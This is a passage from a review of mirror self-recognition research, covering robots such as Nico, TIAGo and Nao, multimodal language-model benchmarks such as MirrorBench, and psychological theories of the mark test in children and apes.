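#### Mimics

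A perfect mimic produces the same sequence of matches as a reflection, so every factor in the product is the same and the program must classify the two alike. The mimic doesn't need to look like an arm or make the same gesture. The program would also classify someone who nodded whenever Nico's motors ran as "self", because it registers only that an object is moving, not how.

A person mimicking Nico lags behind it, and each frame of lag adds two mismatches to every sweep, one at the start, when the motors run but the person is still, and one at the end, when the person moves but the motors have stopped. Together these mismatches divide the likelihood of the self model by about 22. The animate-other model takes no account of Nico's motors, so its likelihood stays the same. With the schedule assumed above, a mimic two frames late would still be classified as "self", but by less than 2 to 1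 per sweep, and a mimic three frames late would be classified as "animate other" by about 12 to 1. The program should therefore classify anyone more than about a quarter of a second late as "animate other". Consistent with this, Stoytchev (2011) reports in *Self-detection in robots* that a version of the three-model method published in 2009 was not confused by a person trying to mimic the robot.

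Infants use spatial information that this formula discards. Rochat and Morgan's three-month-olds distinguished two live views of their own legs that differed in spatial arrangement but not in timing. Nico's program would give both views the same score. Gold and Scassellati note that the general formula could handle joint angles and paths through space, but they chose the yes-or-no version for simplicity. They also suggest that a robot with detailed expectations about where its arm should appear might have more difficulty with a mirror, because the reflection would violate those expectations.

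#### A motionless robot

When Nico and its image are both still, each frame slightly favours the inanimate model, because that model best fits a motionless object. After ten seconds, the odds would be over 40,000 to 1 for inanimate. Three frames of motion with the motors on would bring the odds back to about even, and a fourth would clearly favour self. In practice, a robot that had never moved would not classify its reflection at all, because its vision system would treat the reflection as part of the background.

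Nico's classification of its image as "self" can also fade. If Nico made one sweep and the camera caught the motion in all nine frames, about 35 seconds of stillness would be enough to change the classification back to "inanimate". Nico avoids this only because it moves about every five seconds. A toddler who stands still in front of a mirror presumably still recognizes herself half a minute later.

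#### A delayed mirror

A reflection that is two seconds late moves only when Nico's motors are off, since each sweep lasts about a second. The program therefore treats it like a person moving independently. Even if the lag is constant, the formula does not compare current motion with motor activity two seconds earlier. The earlier time-window method could handle the delay if it were already present during learning, because the window would form around it.

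#### Objects attached to the arm

The program cannot tell the arm from a stick tied to it, because the two move together. It would also classify the arm's shadow as "self". This may be useful for controlling a tool, but it means that "self" covers anything Nico moves that starts and stops with the arm. A mobile that swings for a second after the arm stops is not classified as "self", even though only Nico set it moving, because the extra motion makes the self model thousands of times less likely than the animate-other model.

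In this program, "self" means whatever moves during the same fractions of a second as the motors run. This is narrower than "what I caused", since the last two cases have the same cause but different labels.

### Stoytchev's use of Watson's indices

Other roboticists also drew on conditional probability. Godby and Lane (2006) applied it to a robot in *Robot Self-Recognition Using Conditional Probability-Based Contingency*, and Stoytchev based his method directly on Watson's account of how infants detect themselves.

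Stoytchev used a camera on a tripod and a robot arm with six coloured markers. A program moved the shoulder, elbow and wrist joints at random, a procedure called motor babbling. Each session consisted of 500 commands and lasted about 45 minutes.

The program first learned the delay between a command and the movement it causes. Whenever a marker started to move, the program measured the time since the last command. For the arm's own movements, these delays clustered at about one second because the arm's controller was slow. For unrelated movements, they were spread almost evenly over the five seconds between commands. The program averaged only the most frequent delays, which gave 1.03 to 1.04 seconds whether or not other things were moving independently in the scene.

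It then counted a movement as contingent if it began within 25 per cent of that delay, or between 0.776 and 1.294 seconds after the command. Stoytchev took the idea of a proportional margin from research on timing in animals and people, where longer intervals are harder to judge precisely. For each marker, the program calculated two ratios:

- forward index = contingent movements ÷ commands
- backward index = contingent movements ÷ all movements of the marker

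It labelled a marker "self" if both ratios were above 0.75, and "other" otherwise. Stoytchev's formulas reverse Gergely and Watson's use of the names "necessity" and "sufficiency" for the two ratios. This does not affect the results, since both ratios have to pass the same threshold.

At first, the method rejected part of the robot's own body. The markers near the shoulder didn't move when only the elbow or wrist did, so their forward index was too low. Stoytchev solved this by counting separately for each of the seven possible combinations of joints. A marker now needed a high forward index for only one combination, as well as a high backward index overall. This is essentially the same as narrowing "kicks" to "right-leg kicks" in the earlier ribbon example, except that Stoytchev gave the program a list of combinations, whereas an infant would have to discover the right class.

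| Test | Robot's own markers: forward index | Robot's own markers: backward index | Other markers: forward index | Other markers: backward index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A second robot moves independently | 0.94–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.07–0.23 | 0.10–0.12 |
| Markers on the wall | 0.98–1.00 | 0.84–1.00 | 0.00–0.19 | 0.00–0.18 |
| A second robot copies the first, 0.66 seconds late | 0.94–1.00 | 0.91–1.00 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00–0.01 |

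The program classified every marker in these tests correctly, and the two groups were far apart. The independent robot's backward index of about 0.1 is expected by chance, because the window for a contingent movement covers about a tenth of the time between commands. Stoytchev had only one robot, so the second was a flipped video image of the same arm, edited into the picture.

The copying robot was the easiest to reject because it always moved about 1.7 seconds after the command, well outside the window. But if a robot copied the first robot with a lag of less than about 0.26 seconds, its movements would usually fall inside the window and count as "self". This limit is close to the one estimated above for Nico, but the agreement is partly coincidence, since one limit depends on Stoytchev's margin and slow controller and the other on Nico's frame rate and schedule.

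A mimic causes more trouble if it is present while the program is still learning the delay. In that case, the measured delays had two peaks, and the program estimated a delay of 1.36 seconds, which matched neither robot's. Stoytchev did not fix this fault because he thought a robot would never meet such a persistent mimic in real life. He also cited evidence that animals trained with two different delays learn the average.

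#### The arm on television

In the last experiment, Stoytchev put a television in the robot's view and showed the arm on it live, as filmed by a second camera, a set-up similar to the one Bahrick and Watson used with infants. At first, three of the six markers on the screen failed the test because the arm often moved out of the television picture, where the program could not detect their movement. Stoytchev then had the program check the frames just after each command and, until the next command, ignore any marker that was visible in less than 80 per cent of them. With this change, five of the six counted as "self". The sixth was yellow and looked much like the wall behind it on the screen, so the program tracked it badly.

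The failure therefore came from poor vision, not from a mismatch in timing. Infants may have a similar problem, since a baby whose feet keep leaving the television picture also sees an imperfect match. Stoytchev points out that researchers studying infants have tacitly assumed that the legs are always visible.

#### How it compares with Nico

Stoytchev's method shares two of Nico's limitations. The program would classify both a perfect mimic and a stick tied to the arm as "self", because it uses the timing of a movement and ignores its direction. It would classify a reflection delayed by two seconds as "other", unless the delay was there from the start of learning.

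The two robots would treat a motionless arm differently. Stoytchev's program updates its indices only when it issues a command or a marker moves, so a marker already labelled "self" keeps that label however long the arm rests. The robots might also classify the swinging mobile differently. Stoytchev's program uses the time a movement starts, not how long it lasts, so if the camera registered the swing as one continuous movement, the program would label the mobile "self".

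Stoytchev argues that his method finds causes, while earlier methods estimated only probabilities, because it considers both whether the command is enough to produce the movement and whether the movement ever occurs without it. This seems overstated, since by his own account the two indices estimate conditional probabilities, and Nico's program also uses motion with and without motor activity. The better reason to infer a cause is that both programs choose their movements at random. If a marker reliably moves about a second after unpredictable commands, the commands very probably caused the movement.

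### Learned predictions

Lanillos, Pages and Cheng (2020), in *Robot self/other distinction*, tested a more detailed form of matching on a humanoid robot called TIAGo. The robot waved its hand left and right in front of a mirror, pausing at random, while a neural network learned where the hand would appear in the camera image for each position of the arm's joints. A second network, trained beforehand, checked whether the direction of the visible motion fitted the movement of the joints. After about ten seconds of learning, the program compared its predictions with the camera image and accumulated evidence for "self" as long as the errors stayed small. It classified the mirror image correctly in all 100 trials, which covered ten positions in front of the mirror. It also rejected a similar robot that made the same movements at different times and a person who tried to copy TIAGo. Because this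 method uses place and direction as well as timing, a person who merely nodded in time would be much less likely to be classified as self than with Nico. Lanillos and colleagues say that the robot would still mistake a perfectly synchronised robot for itself, and add that people, too, would feel they controlled an arm that always moved as they intended.

### What the builders claimed

The researchers who built these robots mostly made modest claims. Stoytchev distinguishes self-detection, which his robot does, from self-recognition, which he thinks requires a much more detailed representation of the body. He claims to have produced the first robot that detected itself on a television screen, but thinks it premature to use his model to explain how people or animals detect themselves. Lanillos and colleagues say that robots still cannot pass the original mirror test as animals do, and that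 their own robot had not learned to connect a place in the reflection with a touch on its body.

Gold and Scassellati describe what Nico does as mirror self-recognition and conclude that such recognition does not necessarily require social understanding. They see Nico as support for the theory that subjects recognise themselves in a mirror by matching how a movement feels to how it looks. They concede that Nico did not take the complete mark test, which would require it to know its own appearance and reach for a place on its body, but they did not expect these parts to be very difficult. They also acknowledge that Nico learned in four minutes while children take nearly two years, and suggest that children may be learning a more complicated model. However, two years is the age at which children reach for a mark, which Nico did not do, so a closer comparison is the age at which infants tell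 a live video of their legs from a recording.

Press reports were sometimes less careful. Science Illustrated's *Robot learns to recognise itself in a mirror* says that Nico has passed the mirror test, although it describes the robot recognising its hand. In Yale Alumni Magazine's *I, robot*, Scassellati said that Nico uses "this dumb simple algorithm". He said that self-awareness generally implies an ability to think and reflect about oneself, and that Nico lacks this ability. He suggested that "maybe we shouldn't be thinking of this as a high-level, complex thing".

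Nico is good evidence that a few multiplications per frame are enough to find the moving object that matches one's own movements. It is much weaker evidence that so little computation is enough for whatever leads a toddler to wipe rouge off her nose, because Nico never attempted that task. Scassellati was cautious about inferring how children work from how a robot works. He compared himself to an ornithologist who builds an aeroplane and learns about the forces a bird has to deal with, but not everything about the bird.

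## Robots given more than contingency

Nico could find its arm in a mirror, but its program gave it no way to detect a mark or reach for one. A robot needs several more abilities to touch a mark on itself that it sees in a mirror, as toddlers do with rouge. Whether it learns these abilities or its engineers build them in affects what its success can show about self-recognition.

Hoffmann and colleagues built a system that lets Nao, a small humanoid robot, detect a sticky note on its face in a mirror and move its hand to the note. They say the robot passes the mark test, but admit that they sidestepped some components by engineering them.

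### A process model of the test

Their model groups the steps of the mark test into three stages: identifying the image as oneself, novelty detection (noticing that the mark does not belong on the face) and reaching. To reach, the subject must convert the mark's position in the mirror into a position on its own face, and nobody knows how children or animals do this. Hoffmann and colleagues doubt that the subject works out the mark's position in space from the geometry of the mirror. They think it more likely that a child notes where the mark is relative to her nose or mouth, then reaches as she would if touched there. She might also steer her hand while watching it in the mirror, or feel her way to the mark after a poor first attempt. To tell these methods apart, Hoffmann and colleagues want experimenters to record where children look, how long the reach takes, and whether they ever touch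 the right place on the wrong side of the face.

Hoffmann and colleagues' model leaves out two abilities that Robert Mitchell included in a stricter theory of mirror self-recognition: a full understanding that objects continue to exist when out of sight, and the ability to recognise a body part even when it appears separately from the body. Both would be very hard to program, and the researchers hope that the test does not require them. A robot that passed without them would be evidence that it does not, but only if the robot completed the other stages for itself.

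### What Nao learned and what it was given

Hoffmann and colleagues assumed that Nao could already identify its image from cues other than appearance, so the robot did not complete the first stage itself. TIAGo had done this using movement.

The robot learned what its face looks like. In a simulation, 1,300 pictures of its reflection were collected as its head turned by up to five degrees either way. A neural network learned from most of these pictures to predict the robot's reflection. Subtracting the prediction from the camera image leaves whatever the network did not predict, such as a mark.

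The predictions are never perfect, especially around the eyes, so the program also takes account of how unreliable they usually are at each point:

novelty = (current error − usual error) ÷ variance of the error

In an invented example, predictions are usually wrong by 20 brightness levels at the edge of an eye (variance 100) and by 2 levels on a cheek (variance 4). An error of 30 levels would score 0.1 at the eye and 7 on the cheek, so the program would treat only the one on the cheek as a likely mark.

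Hoffmann and colleagues tested this by adding small coloured squares to the 260 pictures they had kept out of training. Without the correction for variance, many parts of the face stood out and the program could not separate the mark from them properly. The correction mostly solved this, although the outline of the face still stood out somewhat and the eyes still affected detection. The formula suggests that a mark right beside an eye would be harder to find.

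For the real robot, they trained the network again on 800 pictures. They then manually moved Nao's head and left arm so that its hand was close to marks at different places on its face. From these examples, a second network learned the five joint angles to use for each position of the mark in the picture.

| Part of the task | How Nao did it | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the image as itself | It did not; the program assumes this | Engineers |
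| Find the head in the picture | Comparison with a sample picture of a robot head | Engineers |
| Know how the face normally looks | Network trained on its reflection | Learning |
| Notice the mark | Most surprising region of the picture | Learned prediction, engineered rule |
| Have a reason to touch it | Detecting a mark triggers a reach | Engineers |
| Work out where to reach | Network trained on examples | Learning from postures that people chose |

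In the trials, Hoffmann and colleagues used sticky notes of different colours and sizes and moved the note after every reach. They repeated the training and trials with a second Nao, whose covers and touch-sensitive skin made it look very different. They illustrate the behaviour with three examples for each robot but give no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliable the reaching was.

They warn that a mark outside the face could cause an undesired reach because the training postures covered only the face. A change of distance might also misdirect the reach, because Nao always stood equally far from the mirror and the second network links places in the picture directly to arm postures. If Nao stood further back, a mark on its chin would appear closer to the middle of the picture, and its hand might go to its mouth instead.

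The assumption about identity is a more serious limitation. If someone replaced the mirror with a picture of an identical Nao with a note on its forehead, the program would presumably find the note and make the robot reach for its own forehead, which would be a false pass. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the mark test may sometimes measure only the ability to reach for a target on the face using a mirror, and suggest putting someone else's face in the mirror as a control.

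Learning could replace some of the engineering. Hoffmann and colleagues describe a model by Fuke, Ogino and Asada (2007) in which a robot touches its own face, which it cannot see, and learns how the touch corresponds to an estimated visual position. A robot that did this would not need a person to pose its arm, and its learning would be closer to that of infants who practise reaching for touches on their faces. It could use movement to tell whether the image in the mirror was its own, as TIAGo did. But it would then have to use that result to decide whether a mark in the mirror was a reason to touch its own face, a decision Nao never had to make.

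### A mirror as a second camera

Several years earlier, Nico's builders had given their robot a different ability, using a mirror to work out where things are, much as a driver uses a rear-view mirror (Hart and Scassellati, 2012, *Mirror Perspective-Taking with a Humanoid Robot*).

Nico had already learned how the position of its arm relates to its camera images. It then held its hand in several poses in front of a mirror. For each pose, the program calculated the hand's position from the arm's joints and found the reflection's position in the camera images. The program then looked for a single viewpoint that would explain all the reflections. With this viewpoint, it could treat the mirror as a second camera and calculate the position of a reflected object in space.

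The positions that the program calculated through the mirror differed from those it calculated from the joints by 31.55 mm on average, compared with 5.12 mm when Nico saw its hand directly. With an error of about three centimetres, a robot could reach the right part of its face but might miss a small dot of rouge.

Nico recognised its hand by a visual marker attached to it. The method seems to assume that the marker in the mirror is on Nico's own hand, since otherwise there would be no reason to compare its position with Nico's joints. In principle, the poses could be used to test this assumption, because the reflection of another robot's independently moving hand would rarely fit a single viewpoint. But Hart and Scassellati used the fit to locate the viewpoint and then measured its accuracy, without testing whose hand it was.

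### Reports of an imminent mirror test

In August 2012, journalists reported that Nico was close to passing the mirror test. BBC News' *Robot learns to recognise itself in mirror* said Nico would take the test "in the coming months" and quoted Justin Hart, the doctoral student leading the project, as saying, "I'm trying to pass the full mirror test." Science Illustrated reported that Nico had passed, but quoted Hart as saying that his test differed from Gallup's and was "specifically about the robot being able to use a mirror for spatial reasoning".

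Hart's two statements are compatible if one describes what Nico had done and the other what he hoped it would do next. He told the Yale Daily News that Nico would learn a three-dimensional model of its body and colouring, he would change something about its appearance, and Nico would then look in a mirror and identify where its body was different. This would have added the novelty detection in Hoffmann and colleagues' model, but the description does not include reaching for the change. Ambarish Goswami, a scientist at the Honda Research Institute, told the newspaper that the limited self-awareness in the planned test was "purely an image-processing program".

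Reports of what Nico had already done were also confusing. Physics Today's *Student developing first self-aware robot* (2012), a summary of the BBC story, said Nico recognised its arm by appearance alone. Hart had contrasted appearance with motion, but the arm's appearance included an attached marker. *Robot NICO learning self awareness using mirrors* (2012) said Nico could locate its arm "to a very fine degree", while Gizmodo's *No, we didn't just create a self-aware robot* said it did so "very poorly". Gizmodo was right that Nico had located its arm and had not passed a mirror test.

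Even if Hart carried out his plan, Lanillos and colleagues did not think in 2020 that any robot had passed the test as animals do.

The BBC also mentioned Qbo, a robot whose programmers had it respond to particular images of itself with the phrase "This is you, Qbo." This is the simplest form of recognition by appearance.

### Language models with a simulated hand

More recent tests use multimodal language models, which accept images as well as text. These models may have learned a good deal about reflections from the large collections of text and images used to train them, although their developers did not build them for mirrors. They have no familiar body of their own, so experimenters have to assign them one.

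In *MirrorBench*, Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026) put 18 such models in control of a simulated hand. Each scene contains a human or robot body with a mark on it, facing a mirror. The model sees a picture from a fixed camera, chooses one of six directions to move the hand, and then sees the result. It succeeds if the hand comes close enough to the mark within the move limit, which is ten more than the shortest route requires.

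The scenes are the same at all four levels of difficulty. Only the instructions change:

- **Level 0:** Guo and colleagues tell the model that there is a mirror and give it an outline of the reasoning to follow.
- **Level 1:** They mention the mirror but give no outline.
- **Level 2:** They do not mention the mirror.
- **Level 3:** They also do not say that the mark is on the model's own body.

The table shows three of the stronger models, from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI in that order. The first figure is the share of scenes in which the model reached the mark, and the figure in brackets is the share of moves that brought the hand closer to the mark.

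| Model | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% (68%) | 9% (62%) | 0% (51%) | 3% (56%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (67%) | 24% (62%) | 0% (27%) | 0% (28%) |
| GPT-4.1 | 19% (61%) | 27% (63%) | 0% (34%) | 0% (45%) |

Across all levels, a human given the same pictures and moves succeeded every time, while random moves succeeded in 1.5 per cent of scenes and brought the hand closer 49 per cent of the time. No model reached the mark in any scene at Level 2. At Level 3, only Gemini 2.5 Pro reached it, in 3 per cent of scenes, which is too close to the random result to mean much.

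Success depended heavily on instructions. When Guo and colleagues left the mirror out of the instructions, nearly three-quarters of Claude Sonnet 4.5's moves failed to bring the hand closer to the mark, much worse than moving at random. Guo and colleagues attribute such results to "mirror-self confusion", in which a model keeps moving the hand towards the body in the mirror instead of the real one. A toddler would make a similar mistake if she wiped the mirror to remove rouge from her face.

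A pass can still be informative when the subject was told what to do. Nine of the children in Munich touched their mark only after an adult asked them to help clean "the face", but they still had to work out whose face had the rouge on it. The models at Levels 0 to 2, however, already have the information that the mark is on their own body. Level 3 is the closest to the mark test, but the model is still given the task of bringing its hand to the mark, so a success would not show that it would touch the mark without being given that task.

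The roles of movement and appearance are less clear. A model could detect that the hand in the mirror follows its commands, but Guo and colleagues did not test a delayed or unrelated image to see whether this mattered. On average, the models did worse with robot bodies than with human ones at every level, perhaps because their training included more pictures of people. That suggests they handle familiar-looking scenes better, which is different from recognising their own appearance. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may underestimate what newer ones can do.

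### An agent that must discover its own colour

In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Ziliotto, Beneduce and colleagues (2026) used a different task, but it too requires information about the body that only a mirror provides. A language model controls a simulated robot and sees through its eyes, but cannot see the robot's body directly. It must find out the body's colour and go to whichever of three cubes matches, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Eight models each completed 21 trials in every condition.

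| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Qwen 3.6 Plus | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | 90% | 71% | 52% | 43% |
| No mirror | 52% | 14% | 19% | 38% |
| Mirror, but a false statement about the colour | 14% | 43% | 52% | 38% |
| Mirror and other moving robots | 67% | 67% | 38% | 71% |

The trials without a mirror show how often a model can succeed without any evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose correctly in 11 of 21. A model that guessed would do at least that well about 6 per cent of the time, so one such score among eight models is not very surprising. Claude Sonnet 4.6's 19 successes with the mirror are much harder to explain by luck, so it very probably used the reflection.

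Low scores can reflect problems unrelated to the mirror. Ministral 3 14B, which scored lowest with the mirror, named the right colour at some point in 67 per cent of trials but chose the right cube in only 10 per cent. It usually took nearly all of the 100 steps allowed, so its difficulty may have been in finishing the task.

Instructions mattered here too. In every condition with cubes, Ziliotto and colleagues told the model to identify its body colour "using mirror evidence", so it did not have to discover that a mirror would be relevant. In the third condition, the instructions also began by giving the robot the wrong body colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then succeeded in only 3 of 21 trials, although the mirror came into view in all of them. Ziliotto and colleagues see this as a failure to trust vision over language. But the model may have read the colour correctly and rejected the image as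 its own, which would be a reasonable inference if, for example, it had been told that it was red and then saw a green robot.

The condition with other robots comes closest to a test of contingency, because several bodies can appear in the mirror and only one moves as the model commands. Three models did clearly better than chance. However, a model receives only one picture at a time, with a short written record of what came before, so to detect that a reflection moves as commanded, it would have to compare the current picture with a description of the last one. It might more easily choose a robot by its position in the mirror, or get the colour right because another robot happened to share it.

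In a final condition, Ziliotto and colleagues cluttered the room so that the reflection was sometimes hidden. They also changed the task to exploring the room and observing the other robots, without asking the model to find out its own colour. Claude Sonnet 4.6 named its colour correctly in 48 per cent of trials, and no other model exceeded 24 per cent. Ziliotto and colleagues conclude that the ability breaks down when the view is poor, but many models did not name a colour at all, which may have been because they were not asked to.

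*Body Discovery of Embodied AI* (2025) includes four simulated mirror tasks in which an agent must detect both its bodies and their reflections. *Sensorimotor Self-Recognition in Multimodal Large Language Model–Driven Robots* (2025) connects a language model to a real mobile robot and tests whether the model can develop self-recognition from the robot's sensory experience and movement.

### Movement, appearance and reaching

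The robots and models differ in how they connect an image with themselves and in what they do next.

| System | How it connects the image with itself | Does it reach for a mark? | What the researchers supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nico, 2007 | Timing of movement | No | Three models of how objects move |
| TIAGo, 2020 | Timing, place and direction of movement | No | A rule for comparing predictions with the image |
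| Nico, 2012 | Marker on the hand | No | The marker and a method for using mirror geometry |
| Nao, 2020 | Assumed; appearance is used only to find the mark | Yes | The image's identity, a trigger for reaching and sample postures |
| Models in *MirrorBench* | Unclear; instructions supply much of the connection | Sometimes, with a simulated hand | The goal and, at lower levels, facts about the mirror and mark |
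| Models in the colour task | Unclear; movement and position are both possible | No, they go to a coloured cube | The goal and a hint to use a mirror |

Nico in 2007 and TIAGo could pick out their own image by its movement, but neither had to respond to a mark. Nao could reach for a mark but never had to determine whose face it was on. None of the three recognized a marked image as its own from the way it moved and then reached for its own face on that basis.

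Researchers could test for that connection by combining TIAGo's method with Nao's and showing the robot three displays: a mirror, a mirror image delayed by several seconds, and an identical robot that moves independently. The face in each display would have a note in the same place. If the robot touched its own face only at the ordinary mirror, it would be using contingency to guide its reach. If it did so with all three displays, it would be copying the position of a note onto its own face.

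## Lean and rich readings of passing the mark test

A toddler who wipes rouge off her nose at a mirror connects the image with herself and uses it to find something on her own face, which neither Nico nor Nao did. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what she must know about herself to do this. The richest reading is that she has a concept of herself as someone with a mind, and the leanest is that she only has to know that her body is separate from everything else.

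### A concept of oneself

Gallup defines self-awareness as the ability to become the object of one's own attention. Boyle, in *Mirror Self-Recognition and Self-Identification*, points out that this could mean only attending to something that is in fact oneself, as a kitten does when it chases its tail, presumably without realising that the tail is its own. Gallup means that the subject also identifies the object as itself. In that sense, anyone who recognises herself in a mirror is self-aware almost by definition.

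The dispute is about Gallup's further claims. He thinks that identifying oneself depends on a self-concept, which includes a sense of identity, psychological continuity over time, and agency. He also thinks that this self-concept helps a subject understand other minds. For example, a child who knows that she was frightened when a dog barked at her can guess how another child feels when it barks at him. Gallup links the self-concept to social experience as well, because it seemed to affect whether his chimpanzees recognised themselves.

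Boyle objects that a mirror task does not single out any of the subject's psychological properties. A child may have to compare how a movement feels with how it looks, but she need not think about making the comparison, any more than someone reading a road sign has to think about eyesight. Even if she did, she would be thinking about only one mental process, which is far from knowing that she is a continuing person with beliefs and fears.

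The philosopher Stephane Savanah defends a view similar to Gallup's. He argues that a subject who passes treats the reflection as a symbol, that using symbols requires concepts, and that concepts are so interconnected that anyone who has some must have a concept of herself as an agent. Boyle rejects the last two steps. A child can treat a portrait as standing for her grandmother without classifying it as a painting. The child can also understand "blade" through "cut" without knowing that agents with minds do the cutting.

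In his later work, Lewis makes a smaller claim, that toddlers acquire an idea of "me". A young infant feels and acts, but a toddler can also think about herself as the one who does so. Lewis connects this idea with embarrassment, which requires a child to think about herself as the object of other people's attention. In 1989, he and his colleagues reported that embarrassment, but not wariness, was associated with passing the mark test.

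Behaviourists suspect that explaining success on the mark test by a self-concept is circular. Epstein and Koerner (1986), in *Self Concept and Other Daemons*, count the self-concept among the inner causes that psychologists invent when they lack facts, and that explain behaviour only grammatically. Saying that a child touches her nose because she has an idea of "me" explains nothing if our only evidence for the idea is that she touches her nose.

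Lewis can point to other evidence. *Fronto-temporoparietal connectivity and self-awareness in 18-month-olds* (Bulgarelli, Blasi and colleagues, 2019) cites studies in which children who passed also tended to show empathy, use personal pronouns and engage in pretend play. These links make the idea of "me" more than a new name for passing. But they could also arise because some children are more mature in general. The link with empathy remained after researchers allowed for age, but children of the same age can still differ in maturity.

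### Two representations of the same child

Josef Perner proposed in 1991 that a child at a mirror needs two models of herself, one as she really is and one as she appears in the mirror. Thomas Suddendorf later defended this idea, first with Andrew Whiten and then with David Butler. A primary representation models the world as it is now, while a secondary representation can model the past, the future or something imagined.

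Suppose a child's primary representation of her face includes a clean nose, and the mirror shows a red one. If she takes both to represent the same face, they conflict, and she has a reason to check her nose. The difference doesn't matter to her if she takes them to be two faces.

A child who pretends that a banana is a telephone also needs two representations of one thing, so the theory predicts that pretend play and mirror self-recognition appear at roughly the same age. The link between pretend play and passing the mark test fits this prediction, as does the link found in Munich between passing and sustained imitation.

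Suddendorf and Butler also rely on an experiment by Nielsen, Suddendorf and Slaughter (2006), who secretly altered infants' clothing before applying the mark. The infants did worse than usual, but improved once they had seen what they were wearing. New clothes do not affect the match between felt and seen movement, so infants seem to also compare the image with how they expect to look. Alternatively, the mark may stand out less when the clothes are also a surprise, so an infant might recognise herself and still ignore the mark.

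Boyle calls this theory deflationary because it doesn't require children to understand their own minds. It is still a rich reading in the sense used here, because it credits the child with representations of herself. Boyle's main objection is that monkeys use mirrors to find food and other objects. The theory needs to explain why a monkey that can relate a reflected apple to the real one can't do the same with its own body.

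### Using an image without recognising it

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes thinks that passing the mark test takes less self-knowledge than theorists have supposed. A person normally guides her hand to her knee by looking at both directly, but at a mirror she has to guide her hand by an image that appears somewhere else. Heyes calls this the use of "novel, displaced visual feedback to guide action". The only self-knowledge it requires is an ability to tell one's own body from other things.

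Heyes calls the ability "mirror-guided body inspection" because the word "recognition" assumes too much. An animal could use the information in a mirror without thinking about why it is there or why it is useful, just as a driver can follow satnav directions without knowing anything about satellites. Heyes does not consider her description a full explanation, since researchers would still have to work out how animals process this unusual feedback and why some species might be better at using it.

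Boyle replies that monkeys already use displaced feedback. They can steer a cursor on a screen, and Japanese macaques have learned to reach for food and press illuminated keys while seeing their hands only in a mirror. These macaques still failed tests of self-recognition. Heyes could answer that feedback is no longer novel after training, and that she never said this ability was sufficient for passing the mark test. But she would then need to say how unfamiliar feedback must be to count as novel.

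Heyes also doubts that apes have passed at all. Experimenters usually observed the marked animals first without a mirror and then with one. Heyes suggests that the animals may have touched their faces more in the second period because the anaesthetic from the marking was wearing off. In one experiment, 30 chimpanzees touched their marks 2.5 times on average without the mirror and 3.9 times with it. The standard deviation with the mirror was 8.0, so a few animals may account for most of the difference. In another experiment, only one of 11 chimpanzees touched its marks more with the mirror.

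She proposes a better test, in which observers would also count touches to the unmarked ear and eyebrow. Recovery from the anaesthetic should increase touching on both sides. An itchy dye should draw touches to the marked side with or without a mirror. Only an animal that uses its reflection should favour the marked side when the mirror is present and not otherwise. Povinelli, Gallup and colleagues (1997) answered her in *Chimpanzees recognize themselves in mirrors*.

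Toddlers are awake when someone marks them, so the anaesthetic is irrelevant. Heyes's description of what passing requires could still apply to them, but its weakness is that children also respond to their image in ways that guiding a hand does not require, such as becoming embarrassed or saying "me".

### Mitchell's two theories

Robert Mitchell also rejects Gallup's self-concept, but thinks that a subject has to work out that the image is of its own body. In 1993, he proposed two theories of how it might do so. The inductive theory relies on kinesthetic-visual matching, the ability to relate how a movement or posture feels to how it looks. The deductive theory relies on recognising parts of the body by sight.

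| Question | Inductive theory | Deductive theory |
|---|---|---|
| What must the subject understand about mirrors? | Reflections are accurate images of things outside the mirror and change as those things do | The same |
| How does it connect the image with its body? | The image looks and moves the way its body feels | It recognises a part that it can also see directly, such as a hand |
| What else does it need? | A rough visual image of its own outline, derived from how its body feels | The ability to recognise a body part as a separate thing, and a full understanding that hidden things still exist |
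| How does it reach a conclusion about the face? | The whole image resembles its body, so the image is probably of its body | The hand is its own and is joined to the rest of the body, so the face must be its own too |

A child following the inductive theory reaches a conclusion that is probably true but could be wrong, for example if a perfect mimic stood behind a pane of glass. Under the deductive theory, the child's conclusion must be true if her premises are, but one premise is that the hand in the mirror is hers. She could be wrong about that, since toddlers' hands look much alike.

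Mitchell's *Kinesthetic-visual matching and the self-concept as explanations of mirror-self-recognition* (1997) traces the matching model to the French psychologist Guillaume. Mitchell judges the matching model to be coherent and accurate in its predictions, and the self-concept model to be neither.

Boyle asks why the inductive theory needs kinesthetic-visual matching. Monkeys can see much of their own bodies and understand reflections of other things, so they seem to have enough information to infer whose image is in the mirror. Mitchell must therefore explain what the feeling of movement adds to the sight of one's body.

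A child cannot see her own face directly, so knowing what her hands look like does not tell her whose face is in the mirror. But she can feel her mouth open as the mouth in the mirror opens. Boyle herself says that proprioception provides information only about oneself, which makes it more useful here than sight. Mitchell would still need separate evidence that monkeys are bad at matching what they feel to what they see. If their failure at the mirror test is the only evidence, his explanation is as circular as the one behaviourists complain of.

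### Learning what a mirror offers

Katherine Loveland argued in 1986 that much of what changes in the second year is children's knowledge of mirrors. Her account follows James Gibson, who described surroundings by what they allow a perceiver to do. A chair allows someone to sit, and a mirror allows her to see things behind her or on her own face. Children have to discover this because a mirror looks like a window onto another room. On this reading, a child who leaves the rouge alone may know as much about herself as one who wipes it off, but less about mirrors.

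Monkeys that learn to find hidden food with a mirror are a problem for Loveland too, since they have learned much of what a mirror can be used for. She could reply that learning to find food with a mirror need not lead to inspecting one's own face in it. Still, if lack of experience with mirrors were the main obstacle, children who grew up without them should pass much later, and the children in Israeli tents apparently did not.

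### Seeing oneself from outside

Philippe Rochat rejects the choice between having a self-concept and having no sense of self. In 2003, he described five levels of self-awareness that develop in sequence:

1. **Differentiation:** the infant distinguishes its own body from other things.
2. **Situation:** it experiences its body as located among those things and able to act on them.
3. **Identification:** the child takes the image in the mirror to be of herself.
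4. **Permanence:** she recognises herself in old pictures and films.
5. **Self-consciousness:** she also considers how other people see and judge her.

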